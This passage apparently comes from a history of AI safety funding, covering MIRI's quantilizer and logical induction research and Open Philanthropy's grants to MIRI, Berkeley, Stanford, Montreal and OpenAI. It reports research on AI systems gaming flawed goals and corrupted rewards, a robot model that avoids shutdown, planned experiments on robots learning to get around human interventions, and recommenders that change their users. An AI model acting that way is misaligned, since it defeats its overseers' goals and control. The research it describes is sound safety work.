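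MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no goal of avoiding a crash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human traders' strategies earn between $0 and $1 million, with every amount equally likely, except for one strategy in a million that earns $5 million by starting a crash that costs everyone else $10 billion.

| System | Average profit | Expected harm to others | Net result |
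|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the traders (q = 1) | $500,000 | $10,000 | $490,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | $950,000 | $100,000 | $850,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | $995,000 | $1,000,000 | −$5,000 |
| Maximiser | $5 million | $10 billion | about −$10 billion |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 does best of these four. But the designers could work that out only if they knew about the crash, and in that case they could have accounted for it in the goal. In practice they have to guess how cautious to be.

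An older idea, satisficing, is to accept any action that is good enough. The usual objection is that building a maximiser to do the work may be good enough. A quantilizer mostly avoids this problem because people very rarely build maximisers, so γ gives that action a tiny probability.

However, the guarantee is only as good as γ, and it weakens quickly when the system makes many decisions. If a system with q = 0.1 makes ten choices separately, a particular sequence of ten actions can be 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times as likely as it would be under γ. This doesn't matter if each action does its own small harm, but it matters a great deal if ten trades in a row cause a crash. Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

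Other researchers soon took up the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which Laurent Orseau co-wrote, studies an agent that sees a false reward in some situations. Suppose 1% of situations are corrupt and true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A maximiser may settle in a corrupt situation that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that picks at random among the situations showing 0.9 or more will average a true reward of at least 0.81.

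In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed goals. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the goal rewarded it for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning system leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from human play, copying only the attempts that scored best on the flawed goal.

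The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. Compared with a system that imitated all the human play, good and bad, one quantilizer did much better in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also showed that the theoretical guarantee requires a goal that overrates bad behaviour. If the goal underrates good behaviour, either plain imitation or plain maximising has the better guarantee. Only pinball met the condition for the quantilizers' guarantee, yet they did not do especially well in it.

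A similar method is easy to use with language models. If a developer samples ten answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before, so Taylor's bound applies. Her paper is small, but it gives a clear reason for limiting how hard a system optimises a goal that nobody fully trusts.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant led the work on the project's largest result, which is about uncertainty in mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory rules this out. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the basic rules of arithmetic, and a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a perfectly consistent reasoner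 would have to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

An AI system that reads another program's code has the same difficulty. It may have enough information to predict what the program will do, but not enough time to work it out. Earlier researchers had suggested relaxing the rules of probability until someone finds a proof, but this doesn't determine what the probability should be in the meantime.

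Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow mechanical process lists theorems, for example by producing on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders see the prices and place orders to buy and sell, which the market must accept.

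A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what she can lose but no limit to what she can gain. To make this exact, let T₁, T₂ and so on be her trades, including the cash she pays or receives. On day n, consider every "world" W, meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". She exploits the market if the values

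W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), over all days n and all such worlds W

have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them. "Efficient" means that a computer can work out her strategy for day n in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, she has never had more than $5 at risk. By day 1,000 she has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and her profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. The prices therefore fail the criterion.

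Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. Suppose at least one of two statements must be true, but neither has a proof. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5, and her shares are worth at least $10 whichever statement is true. This kind of mispricing can't persist if prices satisfy the criterion.

Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition, because a trader could profit from any efficiently recognisable pattern that the prices ignored. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large n. If a program always gives answers in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this long before anyone could run the program on every input. In the limit, the prices are fully consistent probabilities.

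The method also handles a version of the liar paradox, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy. Otherwise it is false and everyone should sell, so no price seems to work. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price instead of jumping at 50 cents, so there is always some price at which traders neither buy nor sell. This lets a logical inductor have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which MIRI wanted for models of agents that reason about themselves.

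They also proved that a computer can find such prices. The algorithm goes through every efficient trading strategy in turn and gives each a range of budgets. Strategy number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^−(k+b), so all the strategies together can never lose more than $2. Each day the algorithm combines the trades of all the strategies it has reached so far and chooses prices at which the combination can make only a negligible profit. If any single strategy could exploit the prices, the combination could too, so no strategy can.

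Garrabrant and colleagues called the logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds patterns by brute force, testing every possible strategy, and cannot focus on a question somebody needs answered. Most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and nobody can calculate in general how long that is. If a computer could calculate, for any provable statement and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level, it could decide whether any statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

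The link to safety is also indirect. Kumar describes one use, modelling a system whose programmers are unsure of the consequences of their own code. This uncertainty is part of the correction problem, and earlier models left it out. But logical induction provides language for stating the problem and does not solve it. The paper's acknowledgements credit the FLI programme, and in July 2017 *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* (Marquart, 2017) still called it the largest result of the research.

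### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI much more than FLI had, perhaps $1.5 million a year for two years. That would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI already had a budget of about $2 million a year and slightly more than a year's spending in reserve.

Hardly anyone outside MIRI worked on the same questions, so it was hard to tell whether the research was good. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous 18 months. It then recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The inside reviewers were its technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) and its program officer, Daniel Dewey. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

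| Work | Inside reviewers | Outside reviewers | Opinion of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in a theorem prover (Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar) | 2 | 1 | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors (Kosoy) | 2 | 2 | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence (Garrabrant and others) | 2 | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Learning with unbounded delays (Garrabrant and others) | 2 | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
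| Logical induction, then unpublished | 2 | 0 | Not published |

The paper that impressed its outside reviewer deals with a problem for AI systems that design their own successors. A cautious system would want a proof that its successor is safe. If the successor also relies on proofs, the first system has to trust the successor's method of proof. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent and sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a researcher at Cambridge, worked on supporting this kind of reasoning in HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), FLI gave Kumar a separate $36,750 to continue the collaboration. The paper came out in August 2015, days before FLI's grants began, so the grants can't have paid for it.

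The advisers thought the five works together amounted to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. This assessment is not quite a fair measure of what MIRI achieved with the $1.65 million it spent in 2015, because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher would contribute and partly to avoid work that Christiano had helped with. The assessment also left out the result MIRI was proudest of, which nobody outside MIRI reviewed because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential until it was written up.

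Most of the advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years and through deep learning. Ten years later that worry looks right, because deep learning produced the AI agents of 2026 and developers did not need a theory of logical uncertainty to build them.

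MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" but called most of the criticisms reasonable. It mainly replied that the two papers by Garrabrant and others had led directly to logical induction. If the reviewers had missed the papers' importance, MIRI suggested, it may have explained them badly, or nobody may have been able to judge their importance from the papers alone. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, also published detailed responses in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

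Before the reviews, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. If that is right, the bad reviews are weak evidence against the work. But it also means that a funder had almost no way to find out whether MIRI was succeeding, which is a serious problem for an organisation that depends on donations. The later success of logical induction supports MIRI's view of the reviews, because two papers that had looked minor to outsiders were steps towards it.

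### The $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy considered any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible, and settled on $500,000 for one year. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the grant to August 2016. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's budget and the largest MIRI had ever received. Open Philanthropy expected to give about the same amount to academic groups that were good but not among the very best.

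Open Philanthropy funded MIRI mainly because it was unsure of its own low assessment of MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when almost nobody else did, and Christiano, who had thought about them longest of the four advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the research turned out to be much better than it looked, few other funders would support it. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people in the field and a wider variety of approaches. It valued MIRI's pessimism because somebody should look for ways the standard methods could fail. MIRI had also recently started a second research agenda, based on machine learning, which might prove more useful.

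Part of the grant rewarded MIRI for its past work. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed writing by MIRI on value alignment from as early as 2001, when the problem received very little attention. MIRI had also given substantial early support to CFAR and SPARC, both of which Open Philanthropy now funded. A smaller part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

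Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, or afraid that people would associate them with MIRI if they worked on it. It worried, too, that MIRI had little contact with universities. It said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but that it would probably stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

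### Why the 2017 grant was so much larger

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in October 2017 with a grant of $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was two and a half times the previous rate and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The total exceeded the $3 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons. One was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. The other was that it had by then made several more grants on AI risk, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

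The second reason explains why Open Philanthropy felt free to give more, but not why MIRI deserved more, so the case for the larger grant rests mostly on a single anonymous review. A funder that keeps asking experts about a controversial programme will probably find an enthusiast eventually. Open Philanthropy was also still sceptical after weighing its own advisers' opinions. It said it would not usually make such a grant based on one review, and that it gave this one so much weight because it already saw other merits in MIRI.

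The decision makes more sense as an example of hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy concluded only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, not that it was probably valuable. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm is decent evidence for that weaker claim. But very little could count against the claim, because a mathematical programme with no clear application can keep a nontrivial chance of success for a long time.

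In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years for research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships, according to its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. It said its view of the pros and cons was much the same as before. Open Philanthropy's three grants to MIRI totalled $6.9 million, slightly more than FLI had recommended for all 37 of its projects.

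### From research to advocacy

In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private, partly because it feared helping others build dangerous systems. This made its research even harder to judge, though Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would want an easier case to evaluate. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that the main line of research it had started in 2017 had largely failed.

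In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI smarter than people. The team working on agent foundations, the theoretical agenda that FLI had funded, left MIRI the same year. In September 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued for a halt in a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At the start of 2026 MIRI was mainly an advocacy organisation, with a technical team studying how governments could verify and enforce a halt.

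## Open Philanthropy's grants to Berkeley and other universities

In August 2016, the month of its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. The grant was eleven times the size of MIRI's and more than four-fifths of what FLI had recommended for all 37 of its projects. Stuart Russell, who already held FLI's largest project grant, led the centre. Three more university grants followed in 2017. Open Philanthropy's staff chose whom to fund and then worked out the details with the recipients, without holding a competition for any of the grants.

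### A centre for Russell

Russell's seven partners in the centre included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, his colleagues in computer science at Berkeley, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. The other four were computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan, including Michael Wellman, who had an FLI grant to study trading algorithms. The group might study how a machine could learn values from text and video, how it should handle goals that contain vague words such as "health" and "death", and how it should weigh one person's interests against another's.

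Open Philanthropy wanted the centre largely for its effect on other researchers. Students curious about AI safety would have people to ask, and might make a career of it. Researchers already working on AI safety could spend more time on it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help make the subject a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy was studying how donors had built other academic fields, and its impression so far was that successful donors had very often funded new centres. This is limited evidence that centres help, because donors who failed to build a field may have funded them just as often.

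The choice of Russell is easier to defend. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar standing who was more focused on the risks it cared about, and it thought he explained them well. He could also point to some results from the work FLI had funded, which he said was leading to "surprising new ideas for what safe AI systems might look like" (quoted in Conn 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*).

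Russell could not have paid for a centre out of his existing grants. He had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, but the Leverhulme money was spread over ten years and he had already committed most of the total or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was stiff and a decision was unlikely until well into 2017. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who might soon provide a substantial sum and understood that Russell would not announce a centre without one, so it decided not to wait.

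### The forecast for 2018

Open Philanthropy had begun to record numerical forecasts about its grants. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation according to at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisers.

The spending target looked modest compared with Russell's estimate that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. But the grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so to meet the target CHAI would have to spend it faster or find nearly $900,000 a year elsewhere. The National Science Foundation grant would have supplied roughly that amount.

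CHAI missed the target, spending about $1.45 million in 2018 and reaching $2 million only in 2019. Those figures may not include help from a separate non-profit, which received $403,890 in July 2017 to hire contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. Even if the non-profit had spent all of that on CHAI in 2018, the total would have been about $1.85 million.

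CHAI seems to have had enough money, but it hired slowly. It was not looking for donations in late 2017, and at the end of 2018 it still had enough to cover about two years' expenses. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an assistant director arrived in October 2017, more than a year after the launch, and Andrew Critch became the first research scientist in March 2018. AI Impacts had warned in 2017 that slow hiring at the new centres would hold back spending across the field.

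CHAI probably met the condition about its reputation, which required only one adviser to view it favourably. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, says the centre's faculty have an excellent reputation and notes that a leading machine learning conference had accepted three of its papers. This evidence is not very independent, since Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and had received grants from it. The recommendation also credits CHAI with a proof that certain AI systems are "necessarily deferential to humans", which is more than Russell's group had shown.

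So the forecast was wrong on spending and therefore wrong overall. That is no great embarrassment for a 50% forecast. As Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains, Open Philanthropy measures accuracy with the Brier score:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Across the 743 forecasts that staff had marked true or false by March 2022, the average was 0.217, only somewhat better than always forecasting 50%. Staff usually marked their own forecasts, which may have made the average look better than it should.

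Open Philanthropy kept funding CHAI despite the slow start. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists another $200,000 for students and postdocs, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a five-year renewal of $11,955,246, at more than twice the original yearly rate. According to Founders Pledge, CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students in the 2020–21 academic year. The number of students reflects the grant's purpose much better than total spending does, so a forecast about students would have been a better test.

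### Three grants in 2017

Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that a research field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others. A large grant to a professor pays for students and gives them someone to work with.

All three grants ran for four years.

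| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Average per year | Planned use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | $334,400 | About three students; 20% of Liang's research time |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | $600,000 | $1.6M for Yoshua Bengio's group; $0.8M for two McGill professors |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | $362,504 | Four students; 20% of each professor's time |

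The Stanford grant works out to about $111,000 a year per student, including any funding for Liang's own time. Many of FLI's three-year projects had received little more than half that amount per year to cover all their expenses.

FLI published a list of its grantees' papers. Open Philanthropy's pages on these three grants list no papers, so anyone tracing the results has to match papers to grants by author, subject and date. Some papers are likely matches, but their connection to a grant is less certain than it is for the papers on FLI's list.

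**Stanford.** Liang already had an FLI grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, he first received a $25,000 planning grant, which paid for his time discussing a larger one. He proposed to work on attacks that fool machine learning systems, on verifying that developers have implemented a system correctly, on systems that recognise the limits of their knowledge, and on giving a machine its goals through dialogue in ordinary language. He thought progress on these could be measured, though its effect on catastrophic risks would be much harder to judge.

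Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most but funded him anyway. It preferred to leave his agenda open and debate it over the following years, partly because he had once persuaded Dewey of the value of research that Dewey had doubted. Two technical advisers, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, recommended the grant. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's regular advisers, had written papers with Liang.

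The best candidate for an early result is *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which Liang wrote with Steinhardt and Aditi Raghunathan, a doctoral student. Researchers kept breaking each other's defences against tiny, deliberate changes to an image. This paper's method calculates an upper limit on the damage that any such attack could do, including attacks nobody has invented. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, it guarantees an error rate of no more than 35% if the attacker changes each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. That rate would be terrible in ordinary use, but it is a proven limit. The paper came out six months after the grant began, and Liang's FLI grant may still have been running, so both funders have some claim to it. Open Philanthropy later gave him another $1.5 million over three years.

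**Montreal.** Deep learning had been under-represented among FLI's winners, and Bengio ran one of the world's leading deep learning groups. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) argues mainly that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies, so students who learned about safety there would take the subject with them.

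The institute was already fairly well funded. Bengio said he could make good use of another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him that amount. Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University also got the $200,000 a year they had estimated. Some of the technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's plans, but he was free to change the plans.

Bengio's interest in AI safety seems to have come before the grant. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion of the award, one commenter remembers him dismissing the subject three years earlier and credits an FLI conference with changing his mind. Another says that David Krueger, one of his graduate students, ran meetings on AI safety at the institute and played a significant part in the change. Neither commenter credits the grant, though forum comments are weak evidence.

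Krueger later worked on *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), about systems that change the data they will learn from. For example, a program that recommends news can improve its score by finding better articles for its readers, or by changing the readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper offers simple tests for whether a learning algorithm will use the second method. Its acknowledgements list safety researchers at DeepMind and FHI but no funder. The paper is an example of work by the kind of researcher Open Philanthropy hoped to support in Montreal, but it can't be counted as a result of the grant. Open Philanthropy has also given the institute a separate award of $2 million over two years for safety research.

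**Berkeley.** Dragan had co-written the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a robot's reasons for avoiding shutdown. With Levine, who trained real robots, she now proposed to test whether such behaviour would appear in practice. *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* argued that the number of ways to misread a simple goal may grow exponentially as a robot's surroundings become more complex. If so, most of these misreadings will not appear in toy problems.

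In one planned experiment, a robot would be asked to deliver a container of liquid, and it could make the job easier by emptying the container first, which would defeat the purpose. In others, people would stop the robot or guide it by hand while it pursued a fixed goal, and the researchers would record how long it took to learn ways around these interventions. They also planned to study habits that a robot develops from its own experience. In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot that had an early success with rubber erasers came to overwhelmingly prefer picking them up.

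Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* lets the professors change direction during the four years. A likely early product is *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), by Levine, Dragan and their student Siddharth Reddy, which belongs to the part of the proposal on learning goals from behaviour. Like Owain Evans's FLI project, it deals with people who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a boat's pilot expects it to turn faster than it does and keeps overshooting the dock. An observer who assumes the pilot understands the boat may conclude that she wanted to end up past the dock. Reddy and his co-authors watched people do tasks with known goals to learn what those people believed about the controls, then used those beliefs to infer their goals in new tasks. They tested the idea in simulations and with 12 people. The paper appeared seven months after the award, so at least some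 of the work was probably done before the grant.

### Invited grants and open competition

Dewey called these "relationship-based grants". He said Open Philanthropy's interests were a little unusual and hard to explain, so he needed to spend time with professors and students to find projects that suited both sides. The confusion over what FLI would fund supports this approach. So does the worry about relabelled work, since a few months of conversation are a better test of whether a professor cares about the problem than a 15-page grant proposal.

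Invitations also waste less of researchers' time. About 260 of FLI's 300 applicants got nothing, and roughly 38 of those had written full proposals. Open Philanthropy paid Liang to take part in the discussions. Because it was not dividing a fixed sum among dozens of winners, it could also give each group enough for several students over four years.

But a program officer can invite only people he has heard of. FLI's competition funded Heather Roff's weapons database, AI Impacts and Kaj Sotala, and a funder seeking top machine learning professors would probably not have approached any of these recipients. The professors Open Philanthropy approached were also the ones best able to raise money elsewhere, as it partly acknowledged in Montreal's case.

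A competition also lets a funder compare the winning proposals with the losing ones. Open Philanthropy's own university grants in 2017 had no losing proposals, so even if two advisers could say that Liang's plan was good, nobody could tell whether a less famous group would have done more with $1.3 million.

A professor who talks to his funder every month has a reason to choose problems the funder likes, which could make his research less independent. Open Philanthropy tried to avoid this by leaving the research plans open, but it also warned that it would probably not renew Bengio's grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising. FLI's grantees also faced a yearly review, but a committee conducted it, and they did not regularly discuss what to study with their funder. AI Impacts thought that concentrating research in a few large teams might make it easier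 for the teams to keep talking to one another, but would give their members less reason to, since they would have plenty of colleagues close at hand.

Open Philanthropy's choice was probably right for these grants, in part because FLI had gone first. Russell and Liang had both held FLI grants, and Dragan had co-written papers that FLI helped fund, so Open Philanthropy could look at what these researchers had done with safety funding before it committed millions. Russell was also well known enough that no competition was needed to find him.

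In 2017 Dewey was planning a fellowship that would support PhD students directly instead of through their professors. He expected much of the best research to come from people who started thinking about these problems early, most of whom he had not yet met.

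## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended its largest invited grant by far, $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that was building advanced AI. Each yearly instalment of $10 million was larger than FLI's whole first round of about $7 million. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including research on making AI more capable, which was most of what it did.

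### Musk's move to OpenAI

Elon Musk backed OpenAI before Open Philanthropy did. In November 2015, ten months after he pledged $10 million to FLI, OpenAI's founders were drafting the announcement of the laboratory. Musk told them that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he eventually gave about $38 million. This was a small part of the $1 billion, but nearly four times his pledge to FLI.

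Musk's approach had changed along with the size of his gifts. FLI had used his money to pay outside researchers to study how to make AI safe, whereas he backed OpenAI in the hope that the world would be safer if a well-meaning laboratory was among the first to build it. He was particularly afraid of Google's DeepMind, which he said in February 2016 was causing him "extreme mental stress".

### What Open Philanthropy wanted

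OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership. It expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI rather than from the money itself.

Open Philanthropy believed that very few organisations outside universities and government were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, did cutting-edge research and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. A close relationship with a leading laboratory could be useful in many possible futures, whereas a particular line of research might prove irrelevant.

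Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, encourage alignment research and careful study of future policy problems, and help connect OpenAI with groups such as FHI. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years. One question would be whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. This is hard for outsiders to judge, because board meetings and office conversations are private.

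The two organisations had started out with different views on openness. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought it might become important to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to the second view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. But OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds less than this suggests. In January 2016, a few weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk and the others that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment, but that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

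### Personal ties

Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. An earlier connection dated from June 2015, when Sam Altman, another of OpenAI's founders, suggested to Musk that Dustin Moskovitz be one of five people governing the new laboratory.

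These ties were a more serious problem than the ones around the FLI grant. Open Philanthropy's belief that OpenAI was a leading laboratory rested largely on the opinions of its technical advisers, two of whom were OpenAI employees. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, but it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves. Before giving MIRI $500,000, Open Philanthropy had asked a dozen people to review MIRI's research. It described no comparable review of OpenAI, though this grant was 60 times as large. The advisers turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance, but Karnofsky, as a director, would also have to judge the work of people he lived with.

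### Whether the money mattered

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought the price of the board seat was suspiciously low, because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars OpenAI was supposed to have. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously the approval of the main funder of AI safety research. Hoffman worried that people deciding where to put their resources a year later would take the grant as an endorsement.

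One commenter replied that OpenAI hardly needed the endorsement because it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another noted that OpenAI had not necessarily received the billion dollars it had been pledged, which turned out to be important. OpenAI later said that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else (Fortune, 2024). The table compares Open Philanthropy's money with three measures of OpenAI's finances. The last is Sutskever's upper estimate, from July 2017, of the cost of expanding from 600 graphics processors to 5,000.

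| OpenAI's finances | Amount | Open Philanthropy's money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges announced in 2015 | $1 billion | $30M | 3% |
| Donations the non-profit raised | about $135M | $30M | 22% |
| Eightfold expansion of computing, first year | up to $18M | $10M | 56% |

So the grant was large relative to the money OpenAI actually had, and Hoffman's first argument fails. But that makes his reply to the commenters more worrying. He wrote that if the money was significant, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation he thought made AI more dangerous. The timing adds to this concern, because in September 2017, six months after the grant, Musk fell out with the other founders over who would control a planned for-profit company and told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

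Dustin Moskovitz, who provided most of the money, has defended the grant in an online discussion. He considered it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and he was right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit company earlier. Other donors might also have given more. He hoped that the grant had, if anything, slowed AI progress.

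An email from 2017 supports part of this defence. In it, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported that Altman saw a definite path to raising tens of millions of dollars in donations, so OpenAI could probably have replaced the grant's $10 million a year. By March 2019 Altman was discussing a much larger sum, an investment of several billion dollars. The grant may have brought some of OpenAI's research forward by months, but it is unlikely to have changed how far the laboratory eventually got. It is harder to accept that the grant slowed progress. It might have done so by delaying the for-profit company, but it also paid for research that made OpenAI attractive to investors.

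### Safety research at OpenAI

OpenAI produced important safety research in these years. Christiano, who had held a small FLI grant for work on human oversight, led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work on RLHF, the method of training models on people's judgments. The first major paper came out in June 2017, only three months after the grant, and Christiano and Amodei already worked at OpenAI, so the grant almost certainly did not cause it. Open Philanthropy can more plausibly claim credit for some of the later work, though general support can't be traced to particular projects.

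RLHF was also commercially valuable, because developers used it to make chatbots that follow instructions. It is poor evidence for or against the grant, because it was both a safety method that the whole industry adopted and one reason OpenAI's products sold.

The people behind this research later left OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues and launched a competing laboratory, Anthropic, in 2021. Christiano left the same year and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. Open Philanthropy had wanted to make OpenAI a good place to do safety research. It seems to have been one for some years,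 but not reliably enough to keep the people who led the work.

### Karnofsky on the board

The released emails contain the most specific evidence of Karnofsky's influence. In September 2017 Zilis passed on Altman's remark that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. This account is third-hand, and Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything, but it suggests he was willing to use Open Philanthropy's money as leverage.

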